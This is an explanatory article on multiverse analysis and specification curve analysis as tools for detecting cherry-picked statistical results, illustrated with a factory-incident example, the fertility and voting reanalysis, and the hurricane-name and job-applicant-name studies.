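# Specification curves and multiverse analysis as tests for cherry-picked results

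## How true numbers can be cherry-picked, and what rerunning every analysis shows

Multiverse analysis measures how much a statistical result depends on choices that the analyst could reasonably have made differently. The analyst lists those choices, runs the analysis under every defensible combination of them (or a sample, if there are too many), and reports all the results. Specification curve analysis does the same and plots the results in order of size, with a chart beneath showing the choices behind each. Both methods are meant to detect claims that are misleading even though every number in them is true. They took their present form in psychology in 2015 and 2016, though economists had worked on the same problem since the 1980s. Researchers now also apply them to analyses written by AI agents.

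Suppose a factory records 100 safety incidents in 2018, 96 in 2019, 110 in 2020, 90 in 2021, 104 in 2022, 98 in 2023, 101 in 2024 and 99 in 2025. The count fluctuates around 100 with no overall trend. Yet the manager can correctly say that incidents have fallen 10% since 2020, from 110 to 99, and the union can correctly say that they have risen 10% since 2021, from 90 to 99.

The start year is an *analytic choice*, a single decision with two or more options, and here it has seven. A complete set of analytic choices is a *specification*, and each specification yields one estimate. While the start year is the only thing to decide, there are seven specifications. In order of size they look like this:

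| Change to 2025 | −10.0% | −4.8% | −2.0% | −1.0% | +1.0% | +3.1% | +10.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start year | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2018 | 2023 | 2019 | 2021 |

This is a small specification curve, with the estimates on top and the choices behind each one below. The manager's claim is at the far left and the union's is at the far right. The median is a fall of 1%. The two extreme figures come from comparisons that start in 2020, the worst year in the series, or 2021, the best. Those comparisons mostly measure how unusual the starting year was.

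The same thing happens with real estimates of excess deaths, which compare the deaths in some period with the number expected from past years. Levitt, Zonta and Ioannidis (2023), in *Excess death estimates from multiverse analysis in 2009–2021*, calculated excess deaths in 33 high-income countries for the pandemic years 2020 and 2021, using every run of consecutive years between 2009 and 2019 as the baseline. There are 66 such runs (eleven of one year, ten of two, and so on). Germany's result ranged from 4.3% fewer deaths than expected to 4.6% more, so a writer could truthfully report either. For the United States, every baseline gave an excess, ranging from 14.4% to 18.7%. The order of the countries also changed little, with the United States having the highest excess in 50 of the 66 analyses and South Korea the lowest in 59.

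A single analytic choice can decide the conclusions of a whole study. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reanalyzed a study with twelve hypotheses, and one of the analytic choices was the length of the time periods. With periods of 7 or 15 days, no combination of the other choices reproduced the original conclusions.

### Why the options multiply

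The analyst can usually choose more than the start year. Suppose the factory runs day, evening and night shifts, and the analyst may report on any one of them. The baseline for measuring the change can be either the shift's own count in the start year or the change at comparable factories over the same years. Combining the seven start years with the three shifts and two baselines gives 7 × 3 × 2 = 42 specifications.

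Every option for one decision can be combined with every option for the others, so the number of possible analyses multiplies with each added decision. Götz, Sarma and O'Boyle (2024), in *The multiverse of universes*, give the example of three decisions with four options each, which makes 64 analyses. A fourth such decision raises the total to 256, and a fifth raises it to 1,024.

Trying more specifications also produces more extreme results. The factory's total change since 2020 is a weighted average of the changes in its three shifts, so at least one shift must have fallen by 10% or more. By the same reasoning, at least one must have risen by 10% or more since 2021. Someone who wants a dramatic figure in either direction can therefore find one at least as large as the total among the subgroups, and usually much larger, because small counts vary more in percentage terms than large ones.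 The Association for Psychological Science's *Run All the Models! Dealing With Data Analytic Flexibility* gives two examples from research on birth order. One study found an effect only among highly anxious people, and another only when "firstborn" meant the first child of that sex.

The list of specifications that a multiverse analysis runs is called its *grid*. Combining every option with every other gives only a starting point for the grid. In *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) warn that options which are sound one at a time may be unsound together, such as a severe rule for excluding extreme values combined with a small sample and a complicated model. Two related methods work on the same principle. Vibration of effects tracks how far an estimate moves under alternative analyses, and multimodel analysis starts from the premise that there is often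 no single correct model.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, gave the name *researcher degrees of freedom* to the decisions that a study leaves open, such as whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare and what to control for. They looked through about 30 articles in one psychology journal and found different rules for excluding reaction times that were "too fast". Some researchers dropped the fastest 2.5%, while others dropped everything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these rules is wrong, so a researcher could choose whichever one gives the result they want.

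To show what such freedom can do, the three researchers ran an experiment with an absurd result. Twenty undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, then gave their dates of birth. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.040. A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less, so the experiment appeared to show that the song had made people younger.

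Everything in that report was true, but Simmons and colleagues then printed a longer version that showed what it had left out. They had actually tested 34 students using three songs, one of which the short report omitted. They had checked the results after roughly every ten participants, with no rule for when to stop. They had also asked several other questions, and the father's age was only one of the things they could have adjusted for. Without that adjustment, the p-value was 0.33.

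Simmons and colleagues did this deliberately, as a demonstration, but they do not think that researchers generally set out to deceive. They explain that the right decision is often unclear, and that researchers who want a significant result are good at persuading themselves that the convenient option is also the proper one. They say they have done this themselves. *P-hacking* is the practice of trying specifications until one gives a significant result and then reporting that one. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, also write that it can come from ordinary human weakness as well as from an attempt to game the system.

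How much damage does it do? If there is no effect, a single test at the usual threshold has a 5% chance of giving a significant result anyway, which is a false positive, and a 95% chance of not doing so. The chance that *k* independent tests all come out without one is 0.95 multiplied by itself *k* times, and so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^*k*.

If there is no real effect and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% for five independent tests, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Splitting the data into subgroups quickly increases the number of possible tests. The textbook chapter *False positives, p-hacking and multiple comparisons* describes an imaginary researcher who looks for a link between handedness and attention deficit disorder and splits the data in two by age, type of handedness test, gender and whether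 the child lives in town or country. These four splits make 16 possible tests, with a 56% chance of at least one false positive. For 42 independent tests, the formula gives 88%.

But the specifications of one study are not independent, because they reuse the same data. All seven of the factory's changes end in 2025, so if there had been 108 incidents that year instead of 99, six of the seven would have been increases. Correlated tests tend to produce false positives together, which makes the chance of at least one false positive smaller than the formula gives. In the extreme case, where all the tests are really the same test, that chance is only 5%.

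Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who tests two outcome measures, correlated at 0.5, and then their average. The three tests produced at least one false positive 9.5% of the time, about as often as two independent tests would. Three independent tests would do so 14% of the time. Stefan and Schönbrodt likewise found that the rate fell as the correlation between outcomes rose, starting from roughly 40% for ten uncorrelated outcomes.

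Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who uses four common freedoms at once: choosing between outcome measures, adding ten participants per group if the first test is not significant, optionally controlling for gender, and optionally dropping one of three experimental conditions. The simulated data contained no real effect, but this researcher found a significant one in 60.7% of samples. Results from different specifications are correlated, so 30 significant results out of 42 are not 30 independent pieces of evidence. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, therefore test the curve as a whole.

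### The garden of forking paths

This counting assumes that the researcher ran the extra tests. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that a single test can cause the same problem. Write *y* for the data, φ for the analytic choices and *T* for the resulting test. A researcher who fixes the choices beforehand computes *T*(*y*; φ). One who fishes for a result computes *T* under many different φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think that most researchers instead compute a single test, *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), in which the choices depend on the data, so different data would have made other choices seem natural.

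Their clearest example is again a choice of window. Two psychologists had reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. They counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and compared them with all the other days. Another paper, in the same journal and the same year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. If the women in the clothing study had worn a lot of red in the first days of the cycle, the psychologists could have left those days out too, cited the other paper, and felt that they were simply following the literature. The factory manager may also have calculated only one percentage, starting from 2020 because it is a round number. If the peak had come in 2019, he might have started there instead because it was the last year before the pandemic.

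Having run only one analysis is therefore no defence, even if the analyst is honest about it. A p-value describes what would happen in other samples if there were no effect, and that depends on how the analyst would have analysed them. If the analyst would have chosen the analysis to suit each sample, more than 5% of samples will give significant results even when there is no effect.

Gelman and Loken admit that it may seem unfair to criticise researchers for analyses they never ran, but they answer that anyone who uses p-values has already agreed to reason about data that never occurred. For any particular study, they can only infer that different data would have changed the analysis. They rely on indirect signs, such as the lack of a plan written in advance, or two papers on nearly the same subject that divide up the month differently. They have some sympathy for researchers who reply that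 of course different data would have led to a different paper, since a paper should report what its authors found. They say such researchers may well have found something, but must give up the p-value as evidence for it.

### What belongs in the grid

A multiverse analysis runs the analyses that researchers could have chosen but didn't, so its results depend on which ones are included. A *defensible specification* is one that a competent researcher could justify as a test of the question before seeing its result. Simonsohn and colleagues say it should fit the theory, be statistically valid as far as one can tell, and not merely repeat another specification. For example, taking the logarithm of *x* + 1 and taking the logarithm of *x* + 1.1 are effectively the same specification. Competent researchers will still disagree about which specifications are defensible, and Simonsohn and colleagues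 do not expect the method to prevent that.

The disagreement matters because the errors of weak specifications do not simply cancel out. Levitt and colleagues remark that 2009 alone seems a poor guide to how many deaths to expect in 2021. Mortality fell in all 33 countries between 2009 and 2019, so older baselines predict more deaths for 2021 and make the pandemic look milder. Those predictions are too high if the decline was going to continue. The average excess across all 66 baselines, weighted equally, was 4.6 percentage points lower than the excess calculated from the years 2017 to 2019. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) describe the general problem in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*. If an analysis involves five choices with two options each, and one option is better in each choice, only one specification in 32, or 3%, gets everything right, and the median mostly reflects inferior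 analyses.

Some specifications are sound but do not belong together because they have different *estimands*, the exact quantities that analyses are meant to estimate. The factory's two baselines are an example. Comparing the factory with its own earlier count shows whether incidents became rarer, while comparing its change with that of other factories shows whether it did better than they did. A factory can have fewer incidents and still fall behind, so the two baselines can disagree without either being wrong. Short and colleagues give an example from memory and perception experiments, where researchers can score people by the share of answers they get right or by a measure of sensitivity that corrects for a bias towards one answer. Reviewers would accept both scores, although they measure different things.

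A more specific question leaves fewer relevant comparisons in the grid. Suppose the factory put new guards on its machines on 1 January 2021 and the question is whether they helped. Comparing 2023 with 2025 can't answer that, because both years come after the change. The manager's start year, 2020, is now easier to defend because it is the last year before the change. But 2020 alone is still an unreliable baseline. Measured against the average for 2018 to 2020, which is 102, the fall is 3%.

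The choice of specifications can change the verdict of a multiverse analysis. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) reexamines three well-known multiverse analyses, keeping only the specifications that fit a defensible account of cause and effect. One result that had looked fragile still did. In the second case, the known instability came from specifications that no such account supported. In the third, a result that had looked fragile now looked robust, even though the estimates were the same.

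### Fragile, atypical and selected results

People who call a number cherry-picked usually mean several things at once, and a specification curve gives much stronger evidence about some of them than others. A result is *fragile* if it disappears or reverses under other defensible specifications. It is *atypical* if it lies near the end of the distribution of estimates from defensible specifications. It is *selected* if somebody reported it because of what it showed.

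The factory's 1% fall since 2018 is typical, since it is the median result, but it is also fragile, because three of the seven start years give a rise. If an American newspaper put excess deaths at 18.7%, that figure would be atypical, because no baseline gives a higher one. But the finding that far more people died than expected would not be fragile, since even the lowest estimate is 14.4%.

Whether a result was selected depends on what the analyst did and why, which the data do not show. If the manager publishes a five-year comparison every January, as his predecessor did, then in January 2026 he will compare 2020 with 2025 and report a fall of 10%. That is the most flattering figure on the curve, but he did not select it. A different manager, afraid of attention for either a good or a bad result, might calculate all seven changes, see that the change from 2018 is close to zero, and report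 that one. This result is selected, yet it is exactly in the middle of the curve, so no one looking at the curve will suspect him.

An extreme position is still a reason to ask questions, since people who choose a specification for its result end up at the extremes more often than people who don't. How strong a reason depends on the size of the grid and how the specifications are weighted. Someone who chose one of the seven start years at random would get the steepest fall one time in seven (the *m-value* is a probability of this kind), so getting it is very weak evidence of cherry-picking. Establishing that someone cherry-picked requires evidence of how they did the work, such as discarded drafts, a log of the analyses, or an admission like the one Simmons and colleagues printed about their Beatles experiment.

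Preregistration is the other source of such evidence. Researchers record their analysis in a dated plan before they see the data, which keeps them from choosing a specification by its result. But as Del Giudice and Gangestad point out, this does not guarantee that the specification they chose is representative. A multiverse analysis shows what the other defensible specifications would have given, but not why the researchers reported the one they did, so some researchers now preregister the whole grid of specifications.

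## Fertility, religion and politics: the first analysis called a multiverse

The other paper in Gelman and Loken's example, *The Fluctuating Female Vote* (Durante, Rae and Griskevicius, 2013), compared days 7 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with days 17 to 25. It reported that ovulation made single women less religious, more liberal and more likely to vote for Barack Obama, and made women with a committed partner more religious, more conservative and more likely to vote for Mitt Romney. Their explanation was that ovulation draws women towards short-term relationships, which liberal views make easier, but a woman with a partner has more to lose, so religious and conservative views might keep her from acting on the attraction.

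The evidence came from two online surveys of American women with regular cycles who were not using hormonal contraception, 275 in Study 1 and 502 in Study 2. Each woman answered once, so the comparisons are between different women at different points in the cycle. In Study 2, 40.4% of the fertile women in relationships chose Romney, compared with 23.4% of the low-fertility group. Among single women, 86.5% of the fertile group chose Obama, compared with 73.7% of the low-fertility group. Gelman and Loken thought swings this large were implausible because, according to polls, very few people change their voting intention during a presidential campaign.

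The main statistical test was for an *interaction*, meaning that the difference between fertile and other women depended on whether they were single or in a relationship. For religiosity, the p-value of the interaction was 0.012 in Study 1 and 0.004 in Study 2. Study 2 also found significant interactions for social attitudes (on abortion and marijuana, for example), for voting, and for which campaign should receive a one-dollar donation. It found none for fiscal attitudes, and Durante and colleagues had not expected one.

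### Five choices, 120 datasets and 210 datasets

Durante shared the raw data, and in 2016 four researchers reanalysed them under every combination of five choices, in what they called a multiverse analysis, the first to carry the name. The same four (Tuerlinckx, Vanpaemel and colleagues, 2019) later explained in *increasing transparency through a multiverse analysis (and a few other things)* that the idea behind it is that researchers partly construct the data they analyse. The women in the surveys gave some dates and ticked a box, and the researchers turned their answers into the categories "fertile" and "in a committed relationship".

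The first choice was which days of the cycle to compare. The days that count as fertile are a time window, and the days that count as infertile are a comparison baseline, so this one choice contains both of the decisions that the factory manager faced. Durante had been first author of four other papers that each used different days:

| Paper | Fertile days (window) | Comparison days (baseline) |
|---|---|---|
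| 2013, the paper in question | 7–14 | 17–25 |
| 2011 | 6–14 | 17–27 |
| 2012 | 9–17 | 18–25 |
| 2014 | 8–14 | 1–7 and 15–28 |
| 2015 | 9–17 | 1–8 and 18–28 |

Durante and colleagues said they left out days 15 and 16 because it is hard to tell whether a woman is still fertile then, and the days around menstruation because her symptoms might affect her answers. But the main analyses then used only 163 of the 275 women in Study 1 and 303 of the 502 in Study 2.

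The second choice was how to estimate which day of her cycle a woman was on. The researcher estimates when her next period will start and counts back. That estimate can use the gap between her last two periods, the cycle length she says is typical, or the date she expects. The third method was possible only in Study 2. The 2013 paper lists the expected date among the questions in Study 1, but according to the reanalysis, Study 1 never collected it.

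The third choice was whom to call single. Women could describe their relationship status as "dating or involved with only one partner", which could apply to a woman who has been on two dates or one who has been with the same man for years. (The 2013 paper gives this answer as "dating".) Durante and colleagues counted women who chose this answer as single, but they could also have counted them as being in a relationship or left them out. These women made up 20% of the women in Study 1 and 27% in Study 2.

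The last two choices were about which women to exclude. The first was whether to keep everyone or drop women whose cycles fell outside 25 to 35 days, using either the calculated or the reported length. The second was whether to drop women who were not confident about when their last two periods began.

For Study 1 this gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Some are inconsistent because they use a woman's calculated cycle length to find her cycle day but her reported length to decide whether to exclude her, or the reverse. Each mismatch occurs with all five sets of days, three relationship codings and two certainty rules, so it affects 30 combinations. Removing these 60 leaves 120. Study 2 has a third way of estimating the next period, so it starts with 270 combinations, and 210 remain.

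### How often the results were significant

| Outcome | Published p-value | Combinations with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, Study 1 | 0.012 | 6% (7 of 120) |
| Religiosity, Study 2 | 0.004 | 42% (88 of 210) |
| Fiscal attitudes | not significant | 8% |
| Social attitudes | 0.001 | 49% |
| Voting | 0.004 | 46% |
| Donation | 0.002 | 57% |

Only 7 of the 120 combinations (about 6%) give a significant result in Study 1, close to the 5% one would expect on average if fertility had no effect. Tuerlinckx and colleagues call the Study 1 result too fragile to be taken seriously. For fiscal attitudes, where the published analysis found no significant effect, 8% of the combinations give one, so a researcher who wanted a significant result could have found it.

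The results between 42% and 57% are harder to interpret. They look far better than chance, but the 210 datasets contain mostly the same women, and the 2016 analysis did not jointly test the whole curve. The paper concluded that the data are too weak to show whether fertility matters, unless someone can justify choosing some of the options over others.

They also printed the p-values for these four outcomes in a table, with the relationship codings and sets of days across the top and the other choices down the side. Each pairing of a coding with a set of days has 14 p-values beneath it. For social attitudes, statistical significance depends almost entirely on the relationship coding. At least 65 of the 70 p-values are below 0.05 when the "dating" women count as single, as in the published paper, but none are when those women count as being in a relationship.

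The choice of days also affects the religiosity results in Study 2. With the published relationship coding and a fertile window of days 9 to 17, at least half of the 14 p-values are significant when the baseline is days 18 to 25, but only one is when the baseline is all other days. Yet for voting, with the same relationship coding, all 14 p-values are significant when days 9 to 17 are compared with all other days, and at most five are with the days that Durante and colleagues used.

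The certainty rule alone can also change a result. Dropping only the women who were unsure of their dates, and keeping everything else as published, raises the p-value for voting from 0.004 to 0.11. However, a smaller sample gives a larger p-value even when the effect is the same size. The 2016 analysis reported p-values but not effect sizes, so readers can't tell whether the p-value rose because the effect shrank or because the sample did. Del Giudice and Gangestad list unequal precision as one reason two specifications may not be interchangeable.

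### Did the authors pick the days?

The reanalysts took their options from the original authors' own publications where they could, because they wanted options those authors would accept as reasonable. For example, Durante had used days 9 to 17 to define fertility in 2012 and again in 2015, and so could hardly call that definition unreasonable. The options taken from these publications also show that this line of research had no fixed rule for choosing the days. The original authors could choose, and in Study 1 they reported one of the few combinations that gave a significant result.

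That is only grounds for suspicion, because definitions can change between papers for good reasons, such as a new method or a reviewer's request. The table also contains some evidence in the authors' favour. If every other choice in Study 2 stays as published, all five sets of days give a significant result for voting and four of the five do for religiosity, so the authors had little need to pick their days to get significant results there. Study 2 also used the same days as Study 1, so even if the authors settled on those days after seeing Study 1, they didn't choose them to suit Study 2.

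The reanalysts said that their method is not a formal test for selective reporting. It also does not estimate the strength of the evidence for an effect or set a threshold that a result must pass to count as robust. The only summary they suggested was the average of all the p-values, which they likened to the p-value of a preregistered study that had drawn its choices at random from the list.

The original authors' later reply to a commentary is better evidence that the results shaped the paper. In a passage quoted by Tuerlinckx and colleagues, they write that fertility had the predicted effect on single women but "to our surprise" the opposite effect on women in relationships. The introduction to the 2013 paper presents that opposite effect as something the theory gave reason to expect. Tuerlinckx and colleagues call this a clear case of *HARKing*, hypothesizing after the results are known.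 Even so, an effect that was a surprise in Study 1 could have been a real prediction by Study 2.

No multiverse built from these five choices could have revealed this, because all of its specifications test the same interaction. Gelman and Loken had already pointed out that other patterns would also have fitted the theory, such as ovulation making all the women more liberal, or the reverse of the published pattern, with single women becoming conservative and married women liberal. One could explain the reversed pattern by saying that ovulation pulls women away from party loyalty towards more basic impulses.

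### Deflating the multiverse

When half the specifications support one conclusion and half another, one response is to find out which of them are wrong. The 2016 analysis called this *deflating* the multiverse and proposed doing it through better measurement and more precise theory. The relationship question is easy to fix. If the questionnaire had offered an unambiguous set of answers, there would have been one coding instead of three, and the multiverses would have shrunk from 120 and 210 combinations to 40 and 70.

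Narrowing the options for fertility takes more work. There are five sets of days because no theory was exact enough to rule out four of them. Researchers can avoid most of the guesswork by testing for the surge in luteinizing hormone that comes before ovulation, ideally in the same women at different points in their cycles. Durante had used such tests in some of her other papers. If a better measure also replaced the five sets of days with one, only 8 and 14 combinations would remain.

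Preregistration does not reduce the number of defensible analyses in a multiverse, because choosing days 7 to 14 as the high-fertility window is just as arbitrary when researchers do it in advance.

### Critique or inference

Ten years later Gelman, one of the four reanalysts, returned to the case with Rohrer and Hullman in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, which distinguishes three uses of the method. As critique, a multiverse shows that a published analysis could easily have come out differently. As persuasion, it heads off objections by showing that a conclusion holds whichever analysis one chooses, as Rohrer did in a 2017 study that found almost no effect of birth order on a range of personality traits. As inference, it is supposed to tell researchers what to believe when they don't know which analysis is right. Gelman and his co-authors think the method works best as critique and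 worst as inference, and they class the 2016 analysis as critique, a "post-mortem" on one study.

Part of their argument is that a grid customised to one group of authors is a sensible way to find out what those authors might have done, but a poor way to find out whether fertility affects politics. Those authors' habits need not include the best available method. Rohrer and colleagues note that one could have treated fertility as continuous, or asked the women afterwards when their next period actually began. A grid meant for everyone would not be easy to agree on either. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, a blog post about the paper, sees no reason why researchers would agree more easily on a multiverse than on a single analysis.

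The 2016 paper ended with the broader claim that going beyond a single dataset should become standard practice. Rohrer and colleagues concede that readers could understandably take this as advice for all data analysis.

A replication lets us check how well the multiverse would have worked as inference. In *Women Can Keep the Vote* (2014), Harris and Mickes repeated the study with 1,206 women. They classified fertility by the method the original study actually used, which they say the 2013 paper described inaccurately. They found no sign of the interaction for religiosity or social attitudes. For voting, it fell just short of significance (p = 0.08) both when they asked women before the election whom they would vote for and when they asked afterwards whom they had voted for. But voting preferences before the election differed by fertility only among women in relationships, while reported votes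 afterwards differed only among single women.

Gangestad, who reviewed the replication, combined the two sets of answers and found a significant interaction. According to Pacific Standard's *Hormones and How Women Vote*, the original authors also claimed support from the voting results, which they called "in tandem with our results". Harris and Mickes were inclined to doubt the effect because the changes in belief supposed to cause it had not appeared.

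The multiverse holds up well as a critique, since the religiosity result in Study 1 looked fragile in it and did not replicate. But it would have been a poor guide to which of the other effects were real. The interaction was significant in 49% of the combinations for social attitudes and 46% for voting, yet in the new sample the first disappeared and the second partly survived. Trusting only the published relationship coding, which Harris and Mickes also used, would not have helped. Under that coding, at least 65 of the 70 p-values for social attitudes were below 0.05, but all 70 came from the same survey, so a fluke in that sample would have shown up in most of them.

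## Hurricane names and job applicants' names: the specification curve and its joint test

Readers of the fertility study needed to know how often the same grid would give significant results in 49% of the combinations if fertility had no effect, so they could judge whether that share was surprising. Specification curve analysis includes a test for this. Simonsohn and colleagues circulated the method as a working paper in 2015, published it in 2020, and applied it to two studies, one about hurricane names and one about job applicants' names.

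In a specification curve analysis, researchers first list the specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid, and not redundant. They then plot the estimates as a curve and test whether the estimates, taken together, look like what would be expected if there were no effect.

The aim of a specification curve is to reduce the influence of arbitrary choices while keeping the choices a researcher has reasons for. Extreme bounds analysis, an older method from economics, varies only the control variables. A specification curve also varies the measures, the rules for dropping observations and the model. Simonsohn and colleagues think these other choices are often more arbitrary, since adding a control variable can change what the estimate means.

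### 1,728 tests of one hypothesis

In 2014 Jung, Shavitt, Viswanathan and Hilbe reported that Atlantic hurricanes with more feminine names had killed more people. They reasoned that a feminine name sounds less threatening, so people take fewer precautions. Simonsohn and colleagues picked this study because it had started an argument about how to analyse the data. They identified five choices:

| Choice | Published analysis | Options in the grid | Number |
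|---|---|---|---|
| Which storms to leave out | The two deadliest | Up to two of the deadliest and up to three of the costliest | 12 |
| How to measure femininity | Ratings from 1 to 11 | Ratings, or simply male or female | 2 |
| Which regression model | Negative binomial, a model for counts | Negative binomial, or ordinary regression on the logarithm of deaths | 2 |
| How the name matters | More in more destructive storms | Five versions of that idea, or the same in all storms; damage in dollars or logarithms | 12 |
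| What else to control for | Nothing | Nothing, the year, or whether the storm came after 1979 | 3 |

Multiplying the last column gives 1,728 specifications. In a supplement to the published version of *Specification curve analysis* (2020), Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson explain the options but list only six rules for leaving out storms, which would make 864 specifications. The documentation of multiverse, a software package, combines every rule for deaths with every rule for damage, which gives twelve rules and the full 1,728 specifications.

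The supplement gives reasons for treating the alternatives as equally good. Jung and colleagues stated the hypothesis that feminine names lead to more deaths, but they tested whether the effect of the name grows with the damage a storm does. Their test is defensible, because failing to prepare for a harmless storm kills nobody. But 90% of the hurricanes killed at least one person, so it is also reasonable to look for an effect in all of them.

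The original data had no femininity ratings for the two omitted storms, so Simonsohn and colleagues asked 32 people online to rate all 94 names. The new ratings correlated at 0.98 with the old ones overall, but at only 0.67 among the men's names. Raters agree much less about how feminine a man's name like "Andrew" is than about which names are women's, so using the ratings instead of a simple male/female split may add mostly noise.

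The 1,728 specifications leave out some reasonable ones. All of them start from Jung and colleagues' list of storms, which lacks three Atlantic hurricanes (Diane, Isidore and Ernesto). Adding tropical storms, which also have names and kill people, would have more than doubled the sample. Simonsohn and colleagues left these out because few studies can extend their data so easily. They also concede that nobody can think of every valid analysis in one sitting.

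### Reading the curve

The upper part of the plot shows each specification's estimate of how many more deaths a hurricane would cause with a feminine name than with a masculine one. The estimates run from −1 to +12 deaths, with a median of 1.63. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 are positive, the direction Jung and colleagues predicted, but only 37 (about 2%) are statistically significant.

The chart beneath has a row for each option and a column for each specification, with a dot wherever a specification uses an option. Each column therefore shows the choices behind one estimate. If the dots in a row crowd towards one end, that option tends to produce high or low estimates; if they spread out evenly, it makes little difference. For the hurricanes, the columns at the far left have several dots in common, because an analyst can get a negative estimate only by ignoring the year, taking the logarithm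 of damage, using ordinary regression and making a few other particular choices. An analyst who wanted to report that feminine names save lives could find a specification to support it, but the chart would show how unusual that specification was.

The plot has room for only the 50 lowest estimates, the 50 highest and a random 200 of the rest, so the extremes make up a third of the dots but only 6% of the grid. To a reader judging by eye, the results will seem to vary more than they do. In the supplement, Simonsohn and colleagues offer an alternative plot that uses the whole grid. It has a line for each option, showing how common that option is among specifications with similar estimates. About half of the specifications with the lowest estimates leave out the year, compared with about a fifth of those near the median. The highest estimates also tend to come from specifications that leave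 it out.

### Four letters to the journal

Critics of the hurricane study had argued about one specification at a time. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the study, printed four letters, each with an analysis in which the effect disappeared. Two of them objected to including storms with more than 100 deaths. Another said the regression should have let the effect of damage depend on the storm's intensity, and the fourth said damage didn't belong in the regression. Jung and colleagues answered two of the letters in a reply subtitled "Pitfalls of erroneous analyses of hurricanes names".

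Readers of this exchange need some expertise to decide who is right about outliers and damage. Simonsohn and colleagues point out that the journal could have printed nearly 1,700 letters criticizing the result and 37 replies defending it. They also found that the disputed points hardly matter. Even if one keeps the same storms as Jung and colleagues and treats damage as they did, changing almost any other choice makes the result nonsignificant, so it is fragile by their standards as well as their critics'.

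This works because the two sides agreed on a lot. If they had disagreed about nearly everything, each would have drawn up its own grid, and the two curves would only have shown that they disagreed about which analyses are valid. Simonsohn and colleagues say that more analysis of the same data won't settle such a dispute, and that researchers need better theory or training instead.

But the count of 37 doesn't show that names have no effect. With fewer than a hundred storms, a real effect could easily fail to reach significance in most specifications. Someone who believed in the effect could also reasonably doubt that 1,704 of the 1,728 estimates point the same way by chance.

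### Shuffling the names

The third step of the method answers that question by working out what the curve would look like if names had no effect:

1. Take the names off the storms and hand them out again at random. Katrina's deaths and damage may now belong to a storm called Bob. Everything else in the data stays as it was, but any link between names and deaths is now an accident.
2. Run all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data.
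3. Repeat this 500 times, which makes 864,000 regressions.
4. Count how many of the 500 shuffled datasets give a result at least as extreme as the real one.

In 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets, at least 37 specifications were significant. The p-value for the whole curve is therefore 425/500, or 0.85. If names had no effect, one would usually see as many significant results as there really were, or more. (An average of 5% would be about 86.)

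This is a *permutation test*, a method statisticians have used since the 1930s. It suits this problem because it doesn't require estimating how strongly the specifications are correlated. Each shuffled dataset goes through the same 1,728 regressions, so its results are correlated in much the same way as the real ones.

The same feature protects the test against regressions that give false positives too often. In a simulation in the supplement, Simonsohn and colleagues applied an unsuitable model to data with no effect and got significant results more than 40% of the time. The joint tests gave false positives only about 5% of the time, because the comparison curves, made by bootstrapping the data rather than shuffling it, contained the same errors. When the simulated data did contain an effect, the joint tests were more likely to detect it than any single specification.

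The permutation test assumes that any storm could have received any name, which isn't quite true of hurricanes. From 1953 to 1978 forecasters gave Atlantic storms only women's names, and they added men's names in 1979. (The supplement has this the wrong way round.) If the older storms killed more people for some other reason, such as poorer forecasts, women's names would look deadlier than they are, and the test could give a false positive. The test didn't find an effect here, so this problem probably doesn't explain the result.

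### Two findings about job applicants

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés. They randomly gave each applicant either a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha or Jamal, or another name, such as Emily or Greg. They sent most employers four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. They concluded that applicants with Black names got fewer callbacks and gained less from a better résumé.

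The main difficulty in reanalysing this experiment is deciding what counts as a better résumé. The researchers improved résumés in different ways for different jobs, such as by adding a foreign language or a certificate, or by removing a gap in employment. An analyst can use the "high quality" label that the researchers assigned at random, count the improvements, or split the applicants at the median of that count. Another option is to predict each applicant's chance of a callback from the improvements and use the prediction as a score. The prediction can be based on all applicants, only those with Black names or only the others, with or without further controls, and the score can be used as it is or split at the median. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 more definitions, or 15 altogether. With two regression models and three samples (everyone, men only, women only), there are 15 × 2 × 3 = 90 specifications.

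The working paper summarises each curve in three ways and gives each summary its own p-value:

| Finding | Median estimate | Estimates with the predicted sign | Predicted sign and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine hurricane names: more deaths | 1.63 more deaths (p = 0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.156) | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.850) |
| Black names: fewer callbacks | 3.1 points fewer (p < 0.002) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.125) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) |
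| Black names: less gain from a better résumé | 2.0 points less (p = 0.030) | 79 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 13 of 90 (p = 0.162) |

The callback finding holds up very well. When Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the applicants' names, none of the 500 shuffled datasets had as large a median effect or as many significant results as the original, so those p-values are below 1/500, or 0.002.

Mixing men-only and women-only analyses in one grid is normally a concern because they have different estimands. Employers might discriminate against Black men but not Black women, and a joint test could then reject the hypothesis of no effect because of the men alone. This is much less of a concern here because only five of the 90 specifications are nonsignificant. Each of the three samples has 30 specifications, so at least 25 must be significant in each.

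However, the 85 significant results are far fewer than 85 separate checks. Simonsohn and colleagues used the same 90 specifications for both findings to keep the example simple, but they note that this set suits the finding about résumé quality better. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names independently of quality, so redefining quality should barely change the estimated effect of a name on callbacks.

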